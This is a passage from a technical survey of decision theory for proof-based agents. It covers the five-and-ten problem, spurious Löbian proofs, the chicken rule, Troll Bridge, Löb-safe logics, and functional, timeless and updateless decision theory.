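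By Löb's theorem, P is provable and the agent takes the five. Without the theorem, the first five steps would seem to leave open the possibility that P has no proof and the agent takes the ten. A self-fulfilling proof can only lead the agent to take the five, because the agent needs a proof to take the five but not to take the ten.

The agent has not proved anything false. From U's code, it can still prove "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" as well as "A() = 10 implies U() = 0". Both can be true only because A() is not 10. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who knows they will take the $10 and, when asked what would happen if they took the $5, says they would have to be blind. That absurd prediction does no harm because the person was right to reject the $5 anyway, but the agent makes its absurd prediction about the better bill.

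### Why more time does not help

An agent that searches long enough to prove P takes the five, whereas one that gives up sooner takes the ten by default. Further thought cannot correct the agent that finds the proof, because P is true and a sound system (one that proves only true statements) will never refute it. Experience does not correct the agent either, since it never takes the ten and so never sees what the ten pays.

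Löb's theorem, as stated above, concerns proofs of any length, but this agent eventually stops searching, so the argument needs a bounded version of the theorem, in which "provable" means "provable in at most k symbols". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts such bounded arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One of its examples is a program that cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. When this program faces its own copy, it seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate. For large enough k it finds one, so a self-fulfilling proof can also have a good result.

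How large k has to be is an open question. Levine lists as an unsolved problem in the field how much longer the shortest proof of P can be than the proof of "□P implies P". For a particular agent, then, it may be hard to calculate how much searching is enough, and a designer could not easily set a time limit just below that amount.

Making the agent uncertain about its situation often fails too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%.

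### A valid proof from a bad source

In the argument above, the agent does its own searching. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* separates the search from the choice. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the line of work that proof-based agents came out of.) A program called Q hands the agent a proof, and the agent checks it before acting on it. With the two bills as the actions, Slepnev's construction is:

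```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 5:  return 5
    otherwise:      return 10

A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof of a sentence of the form
        "A(Q()) = a implies U() = u, and
         A(Q()) ≠ a implies U() is at most u":
        return a
    otherwise: choose by some other method
```

Slepnev first tried giving the agent a proof about what it would do on receiving that same proof. This cannot work, because a proof cannot contain a statement that includes the whole proof. Statements about Q avoid this problem because they need to contain only Q's source code, not the proof Q produces.

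Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 5 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 implies U() is at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs and returns the first proof of X. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent confirms that it is valid and returns 5, and the universe program returns 5. The second half of X is then vacuously true, so X is true. The system can prove that X is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore takes the five even if its other method would have chosen the ten. The same construction would work if the other branch of U paid a million.

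An agent that checks every proof before acting on it can still be unsafe. This agent checks its proofs, and the one it receives has no flaw. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose any action at all, so a designer has to know more about a proof searcher than that its proofs are valid.

The same goes for a source that gives probabilities instead of proofs. A reader of *What a reduction of "could" could look like* imagined a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else, and an agent that consults a function giving 99% probability both to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, so a test that penalised the function for giving high probability to false statements would not penalise it here.

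Q looks for a harmful proof on purpose, but Slepnev warned that an ordinary search could find one by accident. Suppose the universe program performs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that the ten pays 10 has to follow this computation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, because it relies only on the agent not taking the ten. The spurious proof stays about as long as before, so it may be much shorter than the natural one. An agent might sensibly save time by looking first at actions likely to have short proofs, and could take the five as a result.

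Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about an agent that has no default action and takes whichever bill is better according to the first proof it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proof from the original U is very short. Replacing U with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict makes the shortest proof a spurious one.

The agent can also make the right choice for a bad reason. Slepnev noted that if the long computation returned 0 instead of 10, taking the five would be correct, but the agent might do so because of a spurious proof.

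A reader of Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, suggested identifying spurious counterfactuals by their proofs. "If A then B" would count as silly when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove A or to prove B by itself. Another participant replied that someone could make this test give the wrong result by tampering with the formal system so that some proofs became longer than others. Any proof that the agent behaves correctly would have to depend on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs.

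### What the agent must know about its own search

Demski and Garrabrant's agent returns 5 if it finds any proof with x greater than y, whatever else it has proved, so it is easy to get from "P is provable" to "the agent finds a proof and acts on it". This step is harder to show for the agent in Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with known search order* (2014). For each action, that agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first u for which "if I do this, I get u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has kept.

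Suppose this agent tests a payoff of 5 first for the five-dollar bill, and a payoff of 0 first for the ten-dollar bill. Benson-Tilsen's derivation then goes as follows:

1. Suppose "A() = 5" is provable.
2. Then "A() ≠ 10" is provable, and so is "A() = 10 implies U() = 0".
3. The agent tests 0 before any other payoff for the ten, so it keeps 0.
4. "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" follows from U's code, and the agent tests 5 first for the five, so it keeps 5.
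5. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.

If the system can prove this whole chain, it has proved that if "A() = 5" is provable, then A() = 5. By Löb's theorem it then proves "A() = 5", and the agent takes the five. The chain fails if the agent tests payoffs in a different order. An agent that tests a payoff of 10 first for the ten-dollar bill finds the natural proof at once and keeps that payoff.

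Steps 3 and 4 both infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find and use it. For step 3, the system must prove that if "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" has a proof, the agent will find it before any proof that assigns a different payoff to taking the ten. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always work. If they did, the same derivation with the bills swapped would prove "A() = 10", and the system would contradict itself.

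To make the error, the agent therefore needs both its own source code and the ability to prove something useful about the order in which it searches. Such a proof is easy if the order is simple and may be very hard if it is complicated. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous, and works out what such an agent does for every search order. But an agent that knows little about its search order can still make the error, because a program like Q can supply the proof.

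### The same agent against its twin

The twin problem shows why anyone would want an agent to reason this way. Its universe program calls A() twice, so the agent can prove in a few lines that it gets 10 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both calls return the same move whatever the agent assumes about A(), so it needs no separate rule about copies to rule out the outcomes worth 11 and 0.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ran a proof-based agent on a twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent considers the payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the payoff it is considering. With the payoffs in this report, it first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 11, then for a proof that defecting yields 11, and finds neither. It then finds a proof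 that cooperating yields 10, so it cooperates. The twin runs the same search and also cooperates, so both get 10.

The agent can be certain that no proof exists for 11 only if it has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best choice and do not expect anyone to run the agent.

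A sound proof system keeps the search from going wrong at the first payoff. Soares and Fallenstein note that if the system could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove that cooperating yields 11. The agent would then find that proof at the start of its search and cooperate, so the system would have proved something false. Similarly, if the system could prove that the agent cooperates, it could prove that defecting yields 11, and the agent would defect. A sound system can therefore prove neither, and the agent finds only the natural proofs. Slepnev's 2011 agent also cooperates with its twin, using the chicken rule, which tells it to immediately take any action it has proved it will not take.

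This protection comes from searching the best payoffs first, not from the twin problem itself. Suppose Demski and Garrabrant's agent plays its twin, cooperates by default, and defects only if it finds a proof that defecting pays more. Let P now be "A() = defect implies U() = 1, and A() = cooperate implies U() = 0". If P is provable, the agent finds a proof and defects. Its twin does the same, so the payoff is 1 and the conditional about cooperating is vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so with a long enough search both copies defect and get 1 each, even though the agent can prove that its twin will do whatever it does.

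The agent makes the same kind of inference in the good and bad cases. *Controlling constant programs* points out that whichever action an agent takes, its conditional about the other action is vacuously true. "If I defect, I get 1" is vacuous for the agent that cooperates, just as "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is vacuous for the agent that takes the five. The conditional about defecting is still a good guide, because one can prove it from U's code without first proving that the agent will not defect.

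One possible fix is to let the agent use U's code but not its own. It would then take the ten, and it would cooperate with its twin if U contains two calls to A(). But if the twin runs a differently written program B() with the same output, the agent needs its own source code to prove that A() = B(), and without that proof it cannot show that cooperating yields 10.

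## Repairs to the proof search and what they cost

An agent can keep its own source code among its premises and still avoid the spurious proof, as long as it never proves which action it will take. The best-known way to ensure this is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it has proved it will not take. Vladimir Nesov, who worked with Slepnev on proof-based agents, formulated the rule in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published that December, describes an agent that uses the rule.

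### The chicken rule

Slepnev's agent works in three steps:

```
A():
    1. if the system proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:  return a
    2. for each action a, find a payoff u such that the system
       proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
    3. return the action with the highest u
```

The agent has a halting oracle, so it can tell for certain whether each proof exists.

An agent with a sound proof system never has to carry out the first step's perverse-looking instruction to take the ten after proving that it won't. If the system proved "A() ≠ 10", the agent would return 10, and the system would have proved something false. The same goes for the five. Since a sound system proves only true statements, the agent always goes on to the second step.

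The rule changes what would follow from a spurious proof. Suppose the system proves the statement P, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0". From U's code it also proves "A() = 10 implies U() = 10". U cannot return both, so the system also proves "A() ≠ 10". Without the rule, the agent might take the five, which would make all three statements true. The rule makes it take the ten and get $10, so P is false. To derive P by Löb's theorem, the system would have to prove "if P is provable, then P", but for this agent P would be false if it were provable. A sound system therefore proves only that the ten yields 10 and the five yields 5, and the agent takes the ten.

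When the agent plays against a twin, the rule stops the system from proving "A() = cooperate". The system can still prove "if A() = cooperate, the twin cooperates", so the agent cooperates.

A program on a real computer has no oracle, so it must stop looking for proofs of "A() ≠ a" at some point. Suppose the natural proofs about the two bills have at most L steps, and the agent examines shorter proofs first. A spurious proof can mislead the agent only if the agent finds it before the natural one, so it too has at most L steps. Joining the spurious proof to the natural one gives a proof of "A() ≠ 10" that is only slightly longer than 2L steps. An agent that first checks all proofs up to that length is safe, but its designer has to know L in advance.

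The system also can't prove that the agent is safe. Slepnev's argument assumes that the system is sound, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency.

### Trying the best outcome first

Modal UDT, a version of the proof-based agent, gets the same protection without an explicit chicken rule. Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent, it searches from the best outcome to the worst and acts on the first proof it finds. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action.

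In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT first searches for a proof that taking one of the bills yields 10. It finds the natural proof for the ten-dollar bill and takes that bill. It never searches for a proof that taking the ten yields 0, so such a proof could not affect its choice. This search order has the effect of the chicken rule, because if the agent proved that it would not take some action, it would take an action it had proved it would not take.

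Modal UDT gets the best available outcome in any problem where the payoff provably depends only on the action taken, provided its proof system is strong enough. A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggested a similar procedure. For each action, the agent finds the largest u for which it can prove "if I do this, I get at least u", and takes the action with the largest u. A proof that taking the ten yields at least 0 is harmless because the natural proof guarantees 10.

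### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen worked out how freely a designer can choose the order. As before, the agent records the first payoff it can prove for each action and compares the results. The agent has a halting oracle, and the system can always prove the true payoff, which depends only on the action.

Benson-Tilsen showed that, for each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it tries, so the order of the rest makes no difference. The true payoff is provable, so the search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier, the system proves two different payoffs for the action, and therefore proves that the agent will not take it. Every conditional about that action is then provable, including the first one the agent tries, so the search must have stopped at the first payoff.

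These numbers determine which action the agent takes. In the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the ten, the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tries for the ten is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the five.

| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The five |
| 5 | 10 | The ten |
| 0 | 0 | The ten, if ties go to the ten |

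In the first row, a proof of "A() ≠ 10" would make the agent record 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, so Löb's theorem applies and the agent takes the five. In the second row, the agent finds the natural proof about the ten immediately, whatever else the system can prove.

If the agent counts up from 0 for both bills, the result depends on how it breaks ties. If "A() ≠ 10" were provable, the agent would record 0 for the ten and either 0 or 5 for the five. If ties go to the five, it would take the five in both cases, so the Löbian argument works and the agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had. If ties go to the ten, the argument fails and the agent takes the ten.

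Trying "the ten yields 10" first is safe, but the designer must already know what the ten pays. Benson-Tilsen's corollary concerns a designer who knows which payoffs are possible but not which action earns which. If the action with the lowest first-tried payoff starts below some possible payoff, another action might really earn that higher payoff. The agent would then never choose the action that started lowest, even if it paid a million. Therefore, the only search that guarantees the best action starts every action with a payoff at least as high as any possible one.

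This first payoff can be infinity. The agent can prove "if I do this, I get infinity" only if it can prove that it won't take that action. It would then record infinity for the action and choose among the actions with infinity recorded, so it would take an action it had proved it wouldn't take, and its proof system would have proved something false. This is another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee success. The corollary covers only agents that accept the first payoff they can prove for each action, so it doesn't rule out a different method of evaluating actions.

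### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen was nevertheless dissatisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. An agent that reasons with probabilities could instead take any action it assigns probability zero, but in one framework Benson-Tilsen considered, this might make the action's probability only infinitesimal.

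One defence of the rule is that it takes away very little that the agent could use. The agent can't prove which action it will take, but it can still prove what each action would lead to. If it had already proved that it would take the five, it would have no comparison left to make. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov pointed out that the rule forces the system to have a consistent theory of the consequences of every action. Benson-Tilsen's result is some evidence that an agent that can see every logical consequence of its beliefs can do no better than to give up knowing its action in advance.

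A sound system must be unable to prove the agent's action or anything else that would reveal it, such as what a perfect predictor has predicted or what the agent's exact twin will do. For example, suppose the agent always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and could prove from a scan of its hardware that it will picture a 5. If it can also prove that an agent taking the ten pictures a 10, then "A() ≠ 10" follows in one more step, and the chicken rule applies.

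### Payoffs that depend on what is provable

The guarantees for modal UDT and for Benson-Tilsen's agent assume that only the action affects the payoff. A small change to the five-and-ten problem breaks this assumption:

```
U():
    if A() = 5:   return 5
    if A() = 10:
        if the system proves "A() ≠ 10":  return 0
        otherwise:                        return 10
```

A program that takes the ten without reasoning gets 10, because a sound system cannot prove that it doesn't take the ten. Modal UDT takes the five. Let Q be the sentence "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", and let the agent use the same proof system that U refers to.

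1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent takes the ten.
2. The agent can prove that the five yields 5, so it takes the ten only if it has proved that the ten yields 10 or 5.
3. Either of those results, combined with Q, gives a proof of "A() ≠ 10".
4. U therefore returns 0. So if Q is provable, Q is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

If the agent took the ten, it would get 0, which happens only if the system has proved "A() ≠ 10". The system would then be unsound, so the agent takes the five.

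The problem lies in which possibilities the agent considers. If a system cannot disprove a statement, the statement holds in at least one model of the system, meaning a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. Modal UDT in effect judges the ten by what happens in every model in which it takes the ten. Since it really takes the five, the only such models are strange ones containing extra "numbers" that pass for proofs of false statements. In those models the agent takes the ten because it has "proved" that it won't, and U gives a low payoff in that case. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent takes each action in at least one model, but here the models in which it takes the ten don't show what it would get by really taking it.

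An agent with a stronger proof system than the one in U's code escapes this argument, though someone could write a U to match the stronger system. An agent that doesn't escape gets no warning of its error, because it can prove a definite payoff for each bill.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* tells a similar problem as a story and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, the troll acts if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent:

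```
U():
    if the agent crosses and the system is inconsistent:  return −10
    if the agent crosses and the system is consistent:    return 10
    if the agent does not cross:                          return 0
```

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put unless it proves that crossing is at least as good. Let Q now be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument against crossing is as follows:

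1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields a better payoff, say 10.
3. Crossing cannot yield both −10 and 10, so the system proves that the agent does not cross.
4. The system can also check the proof that crossing yields 10. It can see from the code that the agent crosses if such a proof exists, so it proves that the agent crosses.
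5. The system has contradicted itself, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent proves that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, so it stays. This argument would fail if the agent crossed by default, but Demski points out that one can adjust the troll's conditions to suit the new agent.

It makes sense that the agent stays, since it acts only on proofs and would have to prove its own system consistent to prove the bridge safe. More surprisingly, it becomes certain that the bridge would blow up, rather than remaining unsure.

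A probabilistic version of the agent also stays off the bridge, which looks like a bad choice. This agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0, and otherwise stay if it gives staying probability 0. If neither case applies, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that Q is provable and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of Q, so crossing has an expected payoff of −10 unless its probability is 0. The agent can therefore only have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. So Q is true if it is provable, and Q is again provable by Löb's theorem.

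This argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001. With 10 to gain, crossing would then be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion, but the proof makes it completely sure.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. According to Demski, one kind of learning agent might cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

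### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Demski compares the proof-based agent to an EDT agent in a case like the parasite and the kitten. Petting the kitten is a sign of infection, and crossing the bridge is a sign of inconsistent logic. In both cases the agent adds the action to its beliefs, works out what else would then be true, and avoids the action because it is a sign of something bad, even though the action would not cause it. Anyone who thinks the EDT agent should pet the kitten therefore has a reason to think the proof-based agent reasons badly too.

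One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea and therefore that it was itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Another reader added that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion, so on this view the agent is right about what kind of agent it is.

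Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. The player should have judged the move by its consequences before concluding anything about the skill of someone who makes it. In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more mistakes to come. The reasoning is circular only if those later mistakes are the sole reason for thinking the move foolish.

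This distinction probably excuses the agent that acts only on proofs, which has an independent reason to stay because it can't prove that crossing is safe. It doesn't excuse the agent with probabilities, which could have treated crossing as a calculated risk. Demski, too, finds the probabilistic case much harder to defend. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory answer that the agent can control whether its logic is consistent, and that the troll's conditions are therefore unfair. Demski regards that claim as the crux of the dispute.

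In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski contrasts the original problem with one in which the troll punishes every crossing that past successes do not justify. No agent can build up the successes it needs in that version, so nobody would call an agent irrational for not crossing. In the original problem, the troll does not punish every possible agent, and there is a strong intuition that the agent could cross safely.

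Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, also treats refusing to cross as a mistake and describes a remedy Demski proposed. The agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed would no longer have to agree with every conditional it can prove about crossing. While working through the argument, the agent could suppose that Q is provable and still expect a good result from crossing. It might then cross because it expects that result, so the inference from crossing to an explosion fails and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski says that taking conditional probability as basic, as Hájek does, would also let an agent cross.

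Under this remedy, the agent can no longer rely on logic alone for its estimates. Demski would have it learn them from experience, so that they are accurate for the actions it takes. But an agent that can ignore what it proves about crossing could also ignore a sound proof about another action, so it needs a principled way to decide which proofs to ignore.

Dropping the chicken rule would be worse, because the spurious proofs it blocks are much more common than trolls. Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to a different repair, in which the agent compares proof lengths. Demski regards such repairs as generalisations of the chicken rule that share its weakness.

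### Logics in which Löb's theorem fails

All these arguments use Löb's theorem, so one could try to build an agent to which the theorem does not apply. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for belief, and not only for provability, if an agent meets four conditions:

- It can consider sentences about its own beliefs.
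- If it believes A and believes "if A then B", it believes B.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

Logicians call the last condition positive introspection. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics become inconsistent once agents can consider sentences about themselves. For example, the usual logic of knowledge has the axiom "if I know P, then P" for every P. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every P, including the false ones.

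Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection. One instead requires that an agent believe a statement only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing that statement. The other has a weaker requirement, stated in terms of what the agent knows.

Ahrenbach does not discuss the five-and-ten problem, but we can sketch how such an agent would handle it. The usual proof of Löb's theorem moves from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable". The equivalent step for belief is positive introspection. Without it, the agent can believe "if I believe P, then P" without being forced to believe P. If it takes the ten unless it comes to believe that the five is better, it is no longer forced to take the five.

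The logic removes the argument that forces the error, but the agent could still make the error if it started out believing that it would take the five. It would then believe every material conditional about taking the ten, including "if I take the ten, I get nothing". On that basis it would take the five, which would make its original belief true.

A designer also can't simply give this logic to a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic. If a proof exists, the system can check it and prove that it exists, so provability always meets the fourth condition. The program would have to act on some weaker kind of belief. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with these logics would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where some programs rely on Löb's theorem to do so. An agent facing its exact twin may not need the theorem, since it can see from U's code that the two calls return the same move.

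### Separating the reasoner from its source code

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes an agent that gives each of its decisions a unique number. To evaluate an action, the agent imagines a copy of itself modified only to take that action immediately at the decision with that number. It then tries to prove which modified copy would do best. The copy that takes the ten gets 10 and the copy that takes the five gets 5, so the agent takes the ten.

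The agent proves things about programs that actually take the actions in question, so its conclusions are not vacuously true and no spurious proof arises. One reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observed that the method works because the prover does not have the agent's own source code as an axiom. The drawback is a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and the rest of the world, a separation that an agent inside its world was not supposed to need.

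In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the method has the same difficulty as replacing calls to the agent with a constant. The agent defects if it modifies only itself. It cooperates if it puts the modified copy in both places, but to do that it must already know that both contain the same program. Benson-Tilsen considered evaluating other programs in this way and agreed that it gives correct payoffs when only the action matters. But the reason for letting the agent reason about its own code was to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Nesov raised the same difficulty about replacing the agent with a stand-in, since finding every instance of the agent in the world is the problem that the proofs were meant to solve.

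## Choosing the output of an algorithm: functional decision theory

In the twin problem, an agent defects if it replaces only its own call in the universe program and cooperates if it replaces both calls. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a reason to replace both. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. The agent's machine and the twin's machine each compute this function. Under CDT, the agent asks which physical act would have the best results, and under FDT it asks which output of the function would.

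An FDT agent facing its twin reasons that both are following the same line of thought, so it only has to decide how that line of thought should end. It chooses "cooperate", because both then cooperate and it gets 10, whereas if it chose "defect", both would defect and it would get 1.

### One node for two choices

FDT uses Pearl's graphs but adds nodes for the outputs of functions. The graph for the twin problem looks like this, with arrows running downwards:

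```
        output of the shared function
            /                 \
   agent's choice         twin's choice
            \                 /
              agent's payoff
```

The formula resembles the one for CDT, with a different variable inside the intervention:

```
CDT:  f(a) = E[ payoff | do( act = a ), observations = x ]
FDT:  f(a) = E[ payoff | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]
```

Here E is the expected value, "do" marks an intervention, P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph and x is what it has observed. The node FDT(P, G, x) in the graph stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure on those inputs. The model therefore contains a name for the result of the calculation that uses the model. Quining makes this possible, and the agent can use the name without knowing the result in advance. Soares and Levinstein sum up the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene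 on your algorithm, not on your action".

Setting the top node to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate and gives a payoff of 10, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gives 1. The probability q that the twin cooperates, which CDT holds fixed, does not appear in the calculation.

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent intervenes on its decision rule instead of its act, and the graph includes logical dependence as well as physical causation. Against a twin, the agent needs both changes to cooperate. If it intervened on its rule in the physical graph, or on its act in the graph above, the twin's choice would stay the same and defecting would still yield 1 more than cooperating.

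Yudkowsky and Soares reject dominance arguments that vary the agent's choice while holding fixed something that depends on the same function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If one holds fixed the link between the function and the two choices, switching from defecting to cooperating gains 9. Each theory has its own version of dominance, so they think dominance cannot decide between theories.

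FDT counts a correlation with the agent's choice only if it results from the output of the agent's decision algorithm. Suppose a pink calculator in Paris and a pink calculator in Tokyo work out the same sum. Their answers depend on the same function, but their colours match by coincidence, so replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink. Similarly, the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats does not compute the agent's decision, so FDT uses the same probability of infection, i, for both choices. The agent compares an expected utility of 1 − 10i for petting the kitten with −10i for abstaining, and pets it. FDT thus supports both petting the kitten and cooperating with an exact copy, whereas neither EDT with the given probabilities nor CDT with the physical graph supports both.

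### Timeless and updateless decision theory

FDT has two close relatives, timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky proposed TDT in 2010. Like FDT, it chooses the output of an abstract computation, but it first updates on everything the agent has seen. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation among researchers, FDT and UDT replaced TDT because TDT fails in problems such as counterfactual mugging, where an agent does better on average if it is willing to pay after losing a coin toss. UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, picks the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything, and then follows it. FDT does not update in the usual way either, since an observation only determines which node the agent sets. But the FDT formula above chooses one output at a time, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they would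 prefer to choose policies. Dai does not endorse their causal-style graphs, and hopes to get logical counterfactuals by conditioning on uncertain facts about logic.

All three theories cooperate with an exact twin, because neither copy observes anything that could make the theories disagree. The theories can disagree if one copy sits in a room marked 1 and the other in a room marked 2. The agent in room 1 sets its function's output for the input "room 1", but its twin's choice depends on the output for "room 2". The graph has to specify whether one output changes with the other. An agent that chooses a policy before learning its room doesn't need this specified, because it sets both outputs at once. Cooperating in both rooms gives it 10, while defecting only in room 1 gives it 11 or 0 with equal probability, or 5.5 on average.

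### Supposing that a computation returned something else

To use the formula, an agent must suppose that its function returned something it does not in fact return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of these logical counterfactuals. They don't know how to define an operator that would take any mathematical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which the sentence is true, so they require the agent to start with a graph that shows how each logical fact affects everything else. They say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

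In the five-and-ten problem, the graph has an arrow from A's output, A(), to U's output. Setting A() to 10 deletes any arrows into A() but keeps the arrow to U's output, so U returns 10. Setting A() to 5 makes U return 5, so the agent takes the ten. Like a CDT agent, it does so even if it was certain beforehand that it would take the five.

The calculation is easy only because whoever drew the graph had already decided which facts to keep. Suppose that A's code really returns 5. The following statements then contradict one another:

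- A has the code that it has.
- U returns whatever A returns.
- Programs run according to the usual rules of logic and arithmetic.
- A() = 10.

If the agent supposes that A() = 10, it has to give up one of the other three, and the value of the ten-dollar bill depends on which.

| What the agent gives up | What it then supposes | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| A's code | A runs a different program, which returns 10 | 10 |
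| U's code | The world may pay differently | Anything |
| The rules of logic and arithmetic | The same code gives a different result | 10, if U's code still runs normally |

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of these. The conditional "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is also provable, and a rule that kept it while giving up U's code would bring back the spurious counterfactual. U's code seems to describe how the payoff depends on the action, whereas the conditional is true only because the agent takes the five. A graph can represent this difference by including one arrow and leaving out another, but there is no generally accepted method for deriving the right arrows from the code.

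One option is to give up the agent's code and suppose that it had a different program, as it easily could have. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of FDT in which the agent considers what would happen if it used a different decision function. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, similarly suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true and so involves no contradiction. With either supposition, the agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent that supposes only that its own program is different leaves its twin's program unchanged, and so defects. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent would also have to imagine everything that predicts or copies it changing to match, which again requires a logical counterfactual.

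Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, has three worries about supposing something impossible. Mathematicians who do this in proofs by contradiction accept whatever follows from the supposition. If an FDT agent did the same, it could conclude that taking the ten yields 10, that it yields nothing, and that it yields a round square. The agent's probabilities would also be incoherent, because it would be certain both of the axioms of arithmetic and of an output that the axioms rule out. Finally, if FDT recommends one thing in problem P and another in problem Q, it is unclear whether supposing a different recommendation in P would leave the one in Q unchanged. The case with the numbered rooms raises the same question.

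In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tries to imagine the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of physics depend on mathematics, so that world might have no atoms or electrons, and imagining it would teach an agent nothing about its options. MacAskill says that until someone explains which consequences of the changed sum to keep, FDT is less a new decision theory than a "promissory note". A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, likewise argues that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations.

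Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of such claims, mainly about how copies and predictors would behave if its function gave a different output. Their example is that elliptic curves should have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. This example supports Schwarz as much as it supports them, because mathematicians inferred from a supposed counterexample that a strange elliptic curve would exist, but then proved the theorem by showing that no such curve could exist.

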